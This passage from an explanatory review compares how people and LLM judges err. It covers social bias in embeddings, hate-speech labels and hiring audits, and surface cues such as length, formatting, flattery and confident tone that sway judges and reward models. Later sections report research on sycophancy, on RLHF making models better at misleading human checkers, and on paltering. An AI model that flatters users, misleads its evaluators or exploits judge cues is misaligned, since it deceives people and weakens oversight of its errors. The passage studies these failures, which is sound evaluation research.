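| Men with mathematics, women with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns aren't on the same scale, because the subjects are people in the human test and words in the embedding, so 1.81 against 0.72 doesn't mean that the embedding was more than twice as biased. Only the direction can be compared, and it matched in every case. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated the tests with a second embedding, trained on news articles, and also got significant effects in all of them.

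An association does not necessarily lead to a biased judgment, though. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Lee (2016) in which people's scores on the implicit test did not predict how well they cooperated. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that the embedding test does not separate automatic associations from writers' openly held opinions, since both affect what people write.

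### Bias that comes in with the labels

A classifier can also pick up a bias from the people who label its examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that crowd workers had labelled for toxic language. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

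They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the workers had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet it was more accurate overall on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), presumably because the workers had labelled so many AAE tweets offensive that guessing "offensive" was usually right. Checking accuracy alone would therefore have missed the problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets.

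Only the classifier made these false alarms, since it called the tweets offensive and the workers did not. It exaggerated the workers' tendency. Any errors they shared are among the tweets that both called offensive, where they count as correct because the classifier is scored against the workers' labels.

To find out whether the labels were at fault, Sap and colleagues had three groups rate 1,351 tweets again. On a scale from 0 to 1 for whether a tweet could offend anyone, the control group gave AAE tweets an average of 0.55. The average was 0.44 among workers who were shown the tweet's likely dialect or asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so some of the original labels probably reflected what the raters didn't know about the dialect. But some of the new raters may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the new raters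 were also white, and ratings from AAE speakers would have been a better standard for checking the original labels.

### What survives further training

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had LLMs complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and used a separate classifier to rate each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Across 56 models that could continue the phrase directly, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human writing from web collections used to train LLMs, the figures were 68% and 70%.

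Hu and colleagues then trained three families of models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The models' two figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. When the researchers deleted the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the tweets before training a small model, GPT-2, its bias stayed near its original level or fell below it. This is good evidence that such sentences in the training text cause the bias. But this was an easy case, because the deleted sentences were the kind that the test counts, and few stereotypes are so simple to find and remove.

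Models that developers had trained further on human preferences tended to favour "we" less. Such training can leave other biases in place, however. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions that tempt a model to fall back on a stereotype when it lacks the facts. It correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then adapted the implicit test into a prompt that lists words and asks the model to write one of two group names beside each. If $N(a, X_a)$ is the number of words stereotypical of group $a$ that the model gives to group $a$, then

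$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)} + \frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)} - 1$$

In one typical reply, GPT-4 assigned seven of 14 school subjects to "girl" and the other seven to "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were arts and humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, so the bias score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Random sorting would average 0.

Bai and colleagues found that eight models from 2023 and 2024 showed a significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, although the bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people. They also made the models choose between people. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The models refused only about a fifth of these tasks.

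A dialect can have a similar effect without any mention of race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and their translations into standard American English, as well as unpaired tweets in each dialect. They inserted each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that 12 models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also asked for verdicts in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases with AAE and 62.1% of cases with standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with AAE and 22.8% with standard English. A general bias against misspelled text or nonstandard dialects, such as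 Appalachian English, did not account for the stereotypes.

GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, used much more favourable adjectives than GPT-3 when a prompt named African Americans. The average rating, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know about it, but that the human-feedback training data include no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects.

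Hofmann and colleagues also report that the models' stereotypes of speakers of African American English (AAE) were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. This comparison is uneven because the human surveys, the earliest from 1933, asked people openly which adjectives fitted African Americans, whereas the models responded to a dialect. People also judge the dialect harshly when nobody mentions race. In an earlier experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy when he gave it in AAE. A fair comparison would show people and models the same pairs of texts and ask for the same judgments. The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the size of the effect in current models may be quite different.

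### Changing only the name

Economists have long tested employers by sending out applications that are identical except for the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, and those with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) gives the racial gap in callbacks in that experiment as 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

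Gao and colleagues ran the same design on 14 LLMs. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, one typically Black and the other typically white. The model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone screen. They tested gender in the same way, using male and female names. Positive numbers in the table show how many percentage points the model favoured white or male names by.

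| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, had a racial gap close to the human one. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

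Other audits also find reversed gaps, but not consistently. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which realistic details about the job produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. They also cite an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, one audit of GPT-3.5 found extensive racial and gender bias, while another audit of the same version found none.

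How much bias a model shows seems to depend heavily on the kind of decision it makes. In Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, Claude 3 Haiku showed no reliable racial gap and the largest preference for women. The larger Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus showed the most bias of the models tested when Bai and colleagues made them assign two people to two roles. Bai and colleagues chose that format because psychologists have found that comparing two candidates reveals people's implicit bias better than judging each alone.

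The results differ again for salaries. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five LLMs estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. However, besides the name and pronouns, the versions differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. In a smaller experiment that separated these cues, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models playing the recruiter but in only one of four playing the expert, while the "male" wording raised it every time. An audit of names should therefore change only the names, and it should have the model make the decision that the employer will use.

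### When the bias runs the other way

In their 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that AI which learns from our language "will inevitably inherit human-like prejudices". The published version, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, no longer had the word "necessarily" in its title. The strong claim is wrong, at least for verdicts. Some models favour Black or female applicants over identical white or male ones, which they would not do if they simply reproduced the preferences in human writing.

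The evidence suggests that models absorb social associations during their initial training on text, and that later training changes some of the resulting verdicts, sometimes reversing the bias, but leaves others unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 supports this, since the overt stereotypes improved but those about dialect remained. Gao and colleagues also suspect that later training plays a role, but their audit can't confirm it because they compared different models, only one of them from 2023, and did not test any model before and after that training. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of the bias may also depend on how the prompt frames the task and on gendered language in the job description.

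For someone choosing a second judge, the direction of a model's bias matters more than its origin. A model that favors Black applicants is more likely to pass a Black candidate whom a biased recruiter wrongly rejected, and their disagreement draws attention to the case. But the model also makes mistakes at the expense of white applicants. A model trained on human writing can therefore make different mistakes from people and still be unfair.

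### Is a stereotype always an error?

Some associations are accurate. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how close an occupation's vector was to female words and the share of women in that occupation in American labour statistics. An embedding that links nurses with women helps to predict whether a randomly chosen nurse is a woman, but the same association can worsen a judgement about whether a particular nurse deserves an interview.

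A name-swap audit avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't need an answer key. When two applications that match in every relevant way get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, just as a judge who accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different verdicts on 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, so it made at least that many errors. The audit doesn't show which verdict in each pair was wrong. It also relies on the name being irrelevant, and Keita and colleagues note that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race. An employer who uses a name to guess at education might be right on average, but the guess is unnecessary when the résumé states the applicant's education.

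Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women were younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from the web, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men at work. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a job or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it tended to be associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

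People also wrongly associate working women with younger ages. In an experiment with 459 Americans, a control group estimated the average age of workers in 54 occupations without first looking at pictures of them. When these participants thought an occupation was mostly female, their estimates were about 2.2 years lower, after adjustment for the occupation and the participant. Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for the same occupations. Applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of experience than those with men's names. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it gave the highest scores to older men, although young women scored above young men.

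Both judges therefore err in the same direction when measured against census data, which neither of them produced. This standard is somewhat coarse, because the census data that combine age and gender cover whole industries rather than single occupations. Women may really be younger than men in some of the 54 occupations.

### The same gap on different cases

People and a model can have the same average bias but be wrong about different applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes only for the white name in 953 pairs and only for the Black name in 443, which gives the gap of 2.12 points. A human recruiter with the same counts would have the same gap. The recruiter and the model might favour the white name in the same 953 pairs, but if their choices were unrelated, they would both favour it in only about 38.

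The average can hide even more when errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Llama-3.1-8B had the strongest preference for Black names in the audit, but its gap implies that it favoured the white name in about 1,460 of the 3,643 pairs where its verdicts differed, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 953. Some of these differences may have had nothing to do with race, since each pair also changed the specific name. Testing pairs of different white names would show how often a change of name alone alters the verdict. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that effects also depend on the résumé. For instance, one DeepSeek model rated a human resources résumé higher with women's names than with no name, but did not do so with men's names.

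The human audits and the LLM audits used different applications, so they can't show whether people and models fail on the same applications. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes giving human recruiters the profiles it used to test LLMs, but only as an extension of its method.

Such an experiment would need many recruiters. Each could see only one version of an application, so the effect of a name on a single application must be estimated by comparing two groups of recruiters. With 20 recruiters in each group and a callback rate of about half, the standard error of that effect is 16 percentage points. Pooling 50 applications reduces it to 2.2 points, which is still as large as the typical gap. It would be more realistic to group applications broadly, such as by occupation, and check whether the model's bias is strongest in the same groups as the recruiters' bias.

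The experimenter should also count joint errors separately for each group of applicants, because an overall measure can miss a common cause, as in the example of the misleading referral letters. Suppose a recruiter and a model each wrongly reject 12% of qualified Black applicants and 10% of qualified white ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Both would reject 1.44% of the qualified Black applicants and 1.00% of the qualified white ones, so a qualified Black applicant would be 44% more likely to be rejected by both. If the model instead rejected 10% of the qualified Black applicants and 12% of the qualified white ones, both would reject 1.2% of each group.

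## Testing people and model judges for the same surface cues

In an audit of names, researchers change the name on an application and keep everything else the same. The same design can test for surface cues, which are features such as length, confident tone or formatting that influence a verdict but don't affect whether an answer is right. People and LLM judges often grade the same chatbot answers, so a cue that influences both could lead them to approve the same wrong answers.

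### Changing one cue at a time

The experimenter writes two versions of an answer that have the same content but differ in how much of a surface cue they contain, then asks people and LLM judges which is better. The experimenter should show each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. A judge who ignores the cue will call a tie or pick each version about half the time.

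A simple model helps to interpret the results. Suppose a judge scores an answer by its quality $q$ plus $w$ for each unit of the cue $c$, and prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_A - q_B) + w(c_A - c_B)]}}$$

This is the formula for a reward model's predictions, with the score split into two parts. If $w$ is 0.5, an answer with one extra unit of the cue wins 62% of choices against an equally good answer. A wrong answer one quality point worse than the right one wins 27% of choices with no cue, 38% with one unit and 62% with three.

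The formula describes a judge who is somewhat inconsistent, as people are. An LLM judge with the same $w$ might pick the version with the cue nearly every time because it reliably chooses the answer it scores higher. So if models pick that version more often than people do, this doesn't prove that the cue matters more to the models. The comparison is clearer when people pick the version with the cue only half the time, which suggests that the cue doesn't sway them on average.

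In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built matched pairs of answers for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had an LLM rewrite an answer to add the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that both answers would contain any side effects of rewriting. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict counted. They also tested four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

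It is difficult to change a surface cue without also changing the content. In one example, the longer answer about exercise also mentions jogging for at least 30 minutes a day, so a judge may prefer it for that detail rather than for its length. Adding flattery or references also makes an answer longer. To limit the effect of length, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests other cues only on pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the chosen one.

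### Length and formatting

The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time, and length was one of the two cues on which the LLM judges differed most from people. The preference for length varies widely among other models. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer by 12 points. When Soumik instead cut answers off so that the shorter version was incomplete, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that ignored padding noticed missing content.

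It is less clear whether models favor longer answers more than people do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with those of four LLM judges on answers to scientific questions. In a set of 12,249 comparisons by researchers, length had no clear effect on people's choices, while Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. In a second set of 169 comparisons, people preferred longer answers more strongly than the models did. An increase of one standard deviation in the length difference raised the chance that people chose the longer answer by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 to 11.2 points for three of the LLM judges. The fourth, Skywork, showed no reliable length preference in either set, possibly because its developers had trained it specifically to judge answers.

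These are correlations in existing answers, so length may partly be a proxy for content. *SciArena* (2025), which collected the larger set, reported that its users modestly preferred longer answers. That preference disappeared when Hou and colleagues accounted for differences in content and citations, which is a good reason to prefer matched pairs.

Formatting has a larger effect on most models than on people. Soumik presented the same content as plain prose or in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five LLM judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and people 57%. Soumik concludes that the four models are biased towards markdown and that the formatting doesn't really make the content easier to read. But the human figure comes from only two people and 30 pairs, and some of the difference could arise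 because the models choose more consistently than people.

Evidence from Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that people like formatting more than this. The models in their experiment chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often as people. Lists are therefore a plausible common cause of bad verdicts. But lists can also make an answer easier to read, so preferring them is a mistake only when that preference outweighs something more important, such as accuracy.

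### Wrong answers that read well

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how people and models judge answers when surface cues conflict with accuracy. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions with different deliberate flaws, and edited them as needed. Some answers contained invented names or wrong numbers. Others had major errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day for stress. A third group was correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind had versions of about 100 and 50 words. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with postgraduate degrees, GPT-4 and Claude-1.

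Wu and Aji report the results using Elo, a chess rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. The table converts some of their ratings into the expected share of wins for the answer with factual errors, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer with factual errors | Correct answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several minor errors, long | Short | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
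| Several major errors, long | Short | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| Several major errors, long | Long, poor grammar | 51% | 22% | 63% | 61% |

Both LLM judges and the crowd tended to prefer a long answer with minor errors to a short correct one. They differed over major errors. GPT-4 usually preferred a short correct answer to a long one with major errors, but poor grammar in the correct answer reversed that preference. Experts still preferred the correct answer. Whether human judges share a model's weakness can therefore depend on their expertise.

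The crowd and GPT-4 probably reached their similar verdicts for different reasons. The crowd rated all 12 kinds of answer similarly, and Wu and Aji conclude that they did little fact-checking. GPT-4 sometimes noted an answer's factual errors and preferred it anyway. The crowd and GPT-4 agreed on individual comparisons only slightly more than chance predicts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.11), so their similar average preferences don't show that they made the same mistakes on the same pairs.

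The comparison has other weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote each answer separately, so the content varied along with the flaws. The prompt told the LLM judges to consider the level of detail, which may have led them to favour long answers. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, and both LLM judges date from 2023.

### Confident and hesitant answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed LLMs to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up, checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowd reported factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative answers, and the researchers reported them in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. Even if every crowd report was correct, the workers found only about 9% of the errors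 in authoritative answers and 57% of those in cautious answers.

Judging from the percentages, the researchers found only about 14 errors in the authoritative sample and 6 in the cautious one, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer factual claims. But the crowd reported fewer errors in the authoritative answers, even though these contained more. That is hard to explain unless tone, or something closely related to it, misled the crowd.

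*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested LLM judges, which Hosking and colleagues did not. It added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing their content, and gave each judge a reference answer. In one set of 844 correct answers, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the plain versions, 91.2% of the confident ones and 73.7% of the hesitant ones. Most of the five models tested preferred plain answers, then confident ones, then hesitant ones, so they mainly penalised hesitation rather than rewarding confidence. GPT-4-turbo, however, accepted slightly more of these correct answers when they were hesitant.

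Tone hardly affected the people in the same study. Nine annotators judged 100 questions, three per version, and were 87.3% accurate on plain and confident answers and 87.0% accurate on hesitant ones. They had the reference answer in front of them and didn't need to rely on tone, so this result doesn't contradict Hosking and colleagues. A test of whether tone misleads people and model judges in the same way would have to withhold the reference answer from both.

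The penalty for expressing uncertainty also affects which models appear to be best. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would have a reason to make a model sound more certain than it should.

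### References that nobody checks

Many people favour answers with citations, even when the citations don't support the answer. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from LLMs with web search. Irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones (0.29). *SciArena*'s researchers, by contrast, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), cited in *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), found that such signs of authority can sway both people and LLM judges.

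In the smaller set that Hou and colleagues analysed, people marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. The four LLM judges showed no comparable penalty. In an experiment on the LLM judges alone, Hou and colleagues changed only the reference list. Wrong years or scrambled titles made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to prefer the answer. Attaching the links to the wrong titles reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, although a reader who followed them would reach the wrong sources.

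Wrong past years also lowered the model judges' preference more than future years did, even though future years are obviously impossible. The judges therefore noticed damaged references, but the strength of their reactions did not match how serious the damage was. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because the human judges could open the sources and the models could not.

### Cues that sway mainly one kind of judge

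The gap between LLM judges and people was clearest for flattery. In the matched pairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the flattering version praised the user's question or enthusiastically agreed with their opinion. LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models chose it no more often than people did, so in this test flattery was a weakness only of the LLM judges.

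Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of individual pairs across all five cues. The rate at which each kind of judge chooses the answer with the cue is more informative about bias, because even an unbiased judge can disagree with people often. If people are evenly split between flattering and plain answers, for example, a judge choosing at random disagrees with them on half the pairs.

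A cue can also sway people while barely affecting models. Nahar and colleagues showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, and told different groups different things about who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the logic of the fallacious comments at 2.40 on average with no label, 2.53 with a label saying that AI had written them, and 3.35 with the label "written by human". The labels did not clearly change people's ratings of sound comments, or the ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

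Models may still react to such labels in other tasks. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that LLM judges scored documents lower under an LLM's name than under a human's. It also tested whether judges favour text from their own family of models, a bias that people can't share in the same form. A high score might only mean that the text is good, so the paper first estimated how strict each judge was and how well each model wrote, using pairings of judges and writers from different families. Judges generally scored their own family's text higher than these estimates predicted, though a Claude Sonnet model was the exception.

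Some biases are weaker in newer models. Wu and Aji's crowd workers and both of their LLM judges favoured the first answer they saw, but the five newer models that Soumik tested had almost no such preference.

### How a reward model inherits a cue

The raters described earlier add 0.5 to an answer's score for each unit of a cue. A reward model that can measure both quality and the cue best predicts their choices by using the same weights, so it also learns to add 0.5 per unit. Nothing in the training data marks this part of the score as a mistake.

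If a judge adds half a point for each unit of a surface cue, an LLM trained towards high scores can gain a point either by making an answer one point better or by adding two units of the cue. Adding headings or sounding certain is often easier than getting a difficult fact right, so training tends to increase the cue.

A shared cue can greatly increase joint errors. Suppose again that a wrong answer is one quality point worse than the right one. With no cue, the reward model always scores the right answer higher, so there are no joint errors even though people choose the wrong answer 27% of the time. With three units of the cue, the reward model always scores the wrong answer higher and people choose it 62% of the time, so both judges are wrong in 62% of comparisons.

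A reward model can also give a cue more weight than people do. This may happen when it can easily measure length but can't tell which answer is factually better. Suppose that in the training pairs each extra unit of length comes with 0.4 points of real quality on average. Length then predicts people's choices both because people are biased toward longer answers and because those answers tend to be better, so the reward model could give length a weight as high as 0.9. When a later answer is long without being better, the reward model will overrate it more than people would.

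Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation. In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the matched pairs, where the cue came with less real quality, the five cues had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. However, different people judged the matched pairs and labelled the training data, so differences between the two groups may also have contributed.

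### What training for approval has produced

Sycophancy is the tendency of an LLM to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of task, and found a likely cause in training data. People were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training towards higher reward-model scores sometimes made answers less truthful.

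In the choice model, agreement with the user is another cue with a positive weight, though other cues can outweigh it. For each prompt in which a user suggested something false, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Training against a reward model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can therefore make an LLM more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

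Preference training is probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text seldom dropped an answer because a user objected, but every model with further training did so to some extent. This training included a stage, before preference training, in which models learn from example answers. If the user named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues also found a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, which may explain why some earlier researchers found sycophancy in models without further training.

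Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy does not examine how people perceive the answers. This matters because praise and agreement may affect people differently. People were indifferent on average to the flattering answers in the matched pairs, but the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed favoured answers that shared the user's opinion. A model trained on such data might learn to agree with users more, even if they do not want more praise.

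Approval training can also make wrong answers harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming, where a computer can check whether an output is correct. Skilled people judged outputs from an LLM before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared how often they accepted wrong outputs on tasks that both versions had failed. They conclude that RLHF had unintentionally made the model better at persuading people that it was right. People who check such a model catch fewer of its errors than their record with the earlier version would suggest.

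*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in the language of answers. RLHF raised the share of answers that received a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test based on a marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Paltering is especially hard for a second judge to catch because each statement is true when checked separately.

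### Reducing the weight of a cue

Telling an LLM judge to ignore length seems to achieve little. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, their four judges kept at least 97% of their verdicts. With length control, an analyst instead estimates how much length affects the verdicts, then calculates what the results would have been if both answers had been equally long. In the worked example, this would reduce the wrong answer's share of wins from 62% to 27%. The correction can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves for being more complete, and it doesn't change the verdict on any individual pair.

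Asking about accuracy separately had a much larger effect in Wu and Aji's experiment. When GPT-4 compared overall quality, its ratings implied that a fluent answer with major factual errors would beat a correct but ungrammatical one 63% of the time. When it compared accuracy alone, the figure fell to 22%. Separate questions did not help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones.

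Soumik tested a combined method in which a model judge scored answers on five criteria, reasoned step by step, and then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result counted as a tie. On 400 comparisons, this raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to about 70% for each. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could have been due to chance. But agreement with people is a poor measure of success when the same cue biases people, because sharing their bias can raise a judge's agreement with them.

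A reward model can also learn from matched pairs not to favor a cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the cue and rewrote the rejected answer to include it, keeping it labeled as rejected. After reward models were trained further on these pairs, the average gap between how often they and people chose the version with the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

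The benefit of the extra training depended on the cue. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not preferred these two cues more than people did, so the training overcorrected the models. A developer should measure how strongly both people and the model prefer each cue before deciding which cues to train against. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, so their results don't show whether an LLM trained with a corrected reward model would produce fewer wrong answers that people accept.

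## Finding questions of fact and reasoning on which both go wrong

Length, tone and formatting can mislead people and LLMs when they compare others' answers, but both also make mistakes when they answer questions themselves. When both are marked wrong on the same question, they may have learned the same falsehood or used the same shortcut, the question may simply be hard, or the answer key may be wrong.

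### Falsehoods that both have learned

GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked to multiply 1241 by 123 (the correct answer is 152643). It also wrongly answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) argue in *TruthfulQA* that these mistakes have different origins. GPT-3 had not learned multiplication well enough, so a better model should make fewer such errors. But people often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model that predicts human writing well will give that answer a high probability. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, and they expected better text predictors to produce more of them.

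Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 short questions in TruthfulQA, which cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They started with questions that they thought some people would answer falsely, tested them on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as truthful if it made no false claim, so "no comment" was a truthful answer.

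The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless reply about not being able to see anything, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Odd phrasing could also have caused the false answers. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. A second family of models showed the same decline with size, although nobody had selected the questions to fool it. These results are good evidence that the models had learned many of the falsehoods from text.

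These results are now out of date. The models had learned mainly to predict text, and Lin and colleagues expected further training to improve truthfulness more than making them larger would. Newer models they added to the paper did better, though still much worse than a person. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a later model may have learned them directly. A high score today would therefore be weak evidence that a model avoids misconceptions in general.

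*TruthfulQA* also provides little evidence of how often people believe the falsehoods. Its human score of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with a suggested two minutes for each and internet access, which made it possible to look up claims such as whether coughing stops a heart attack. Counting joint errors would require giving the questions to many people without internet access and recording their answers. Because the questions are open-ended, matching wrong answers would suggest a shared source. For example, two judges who both say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck have almost certainly drawn on the same superstition.

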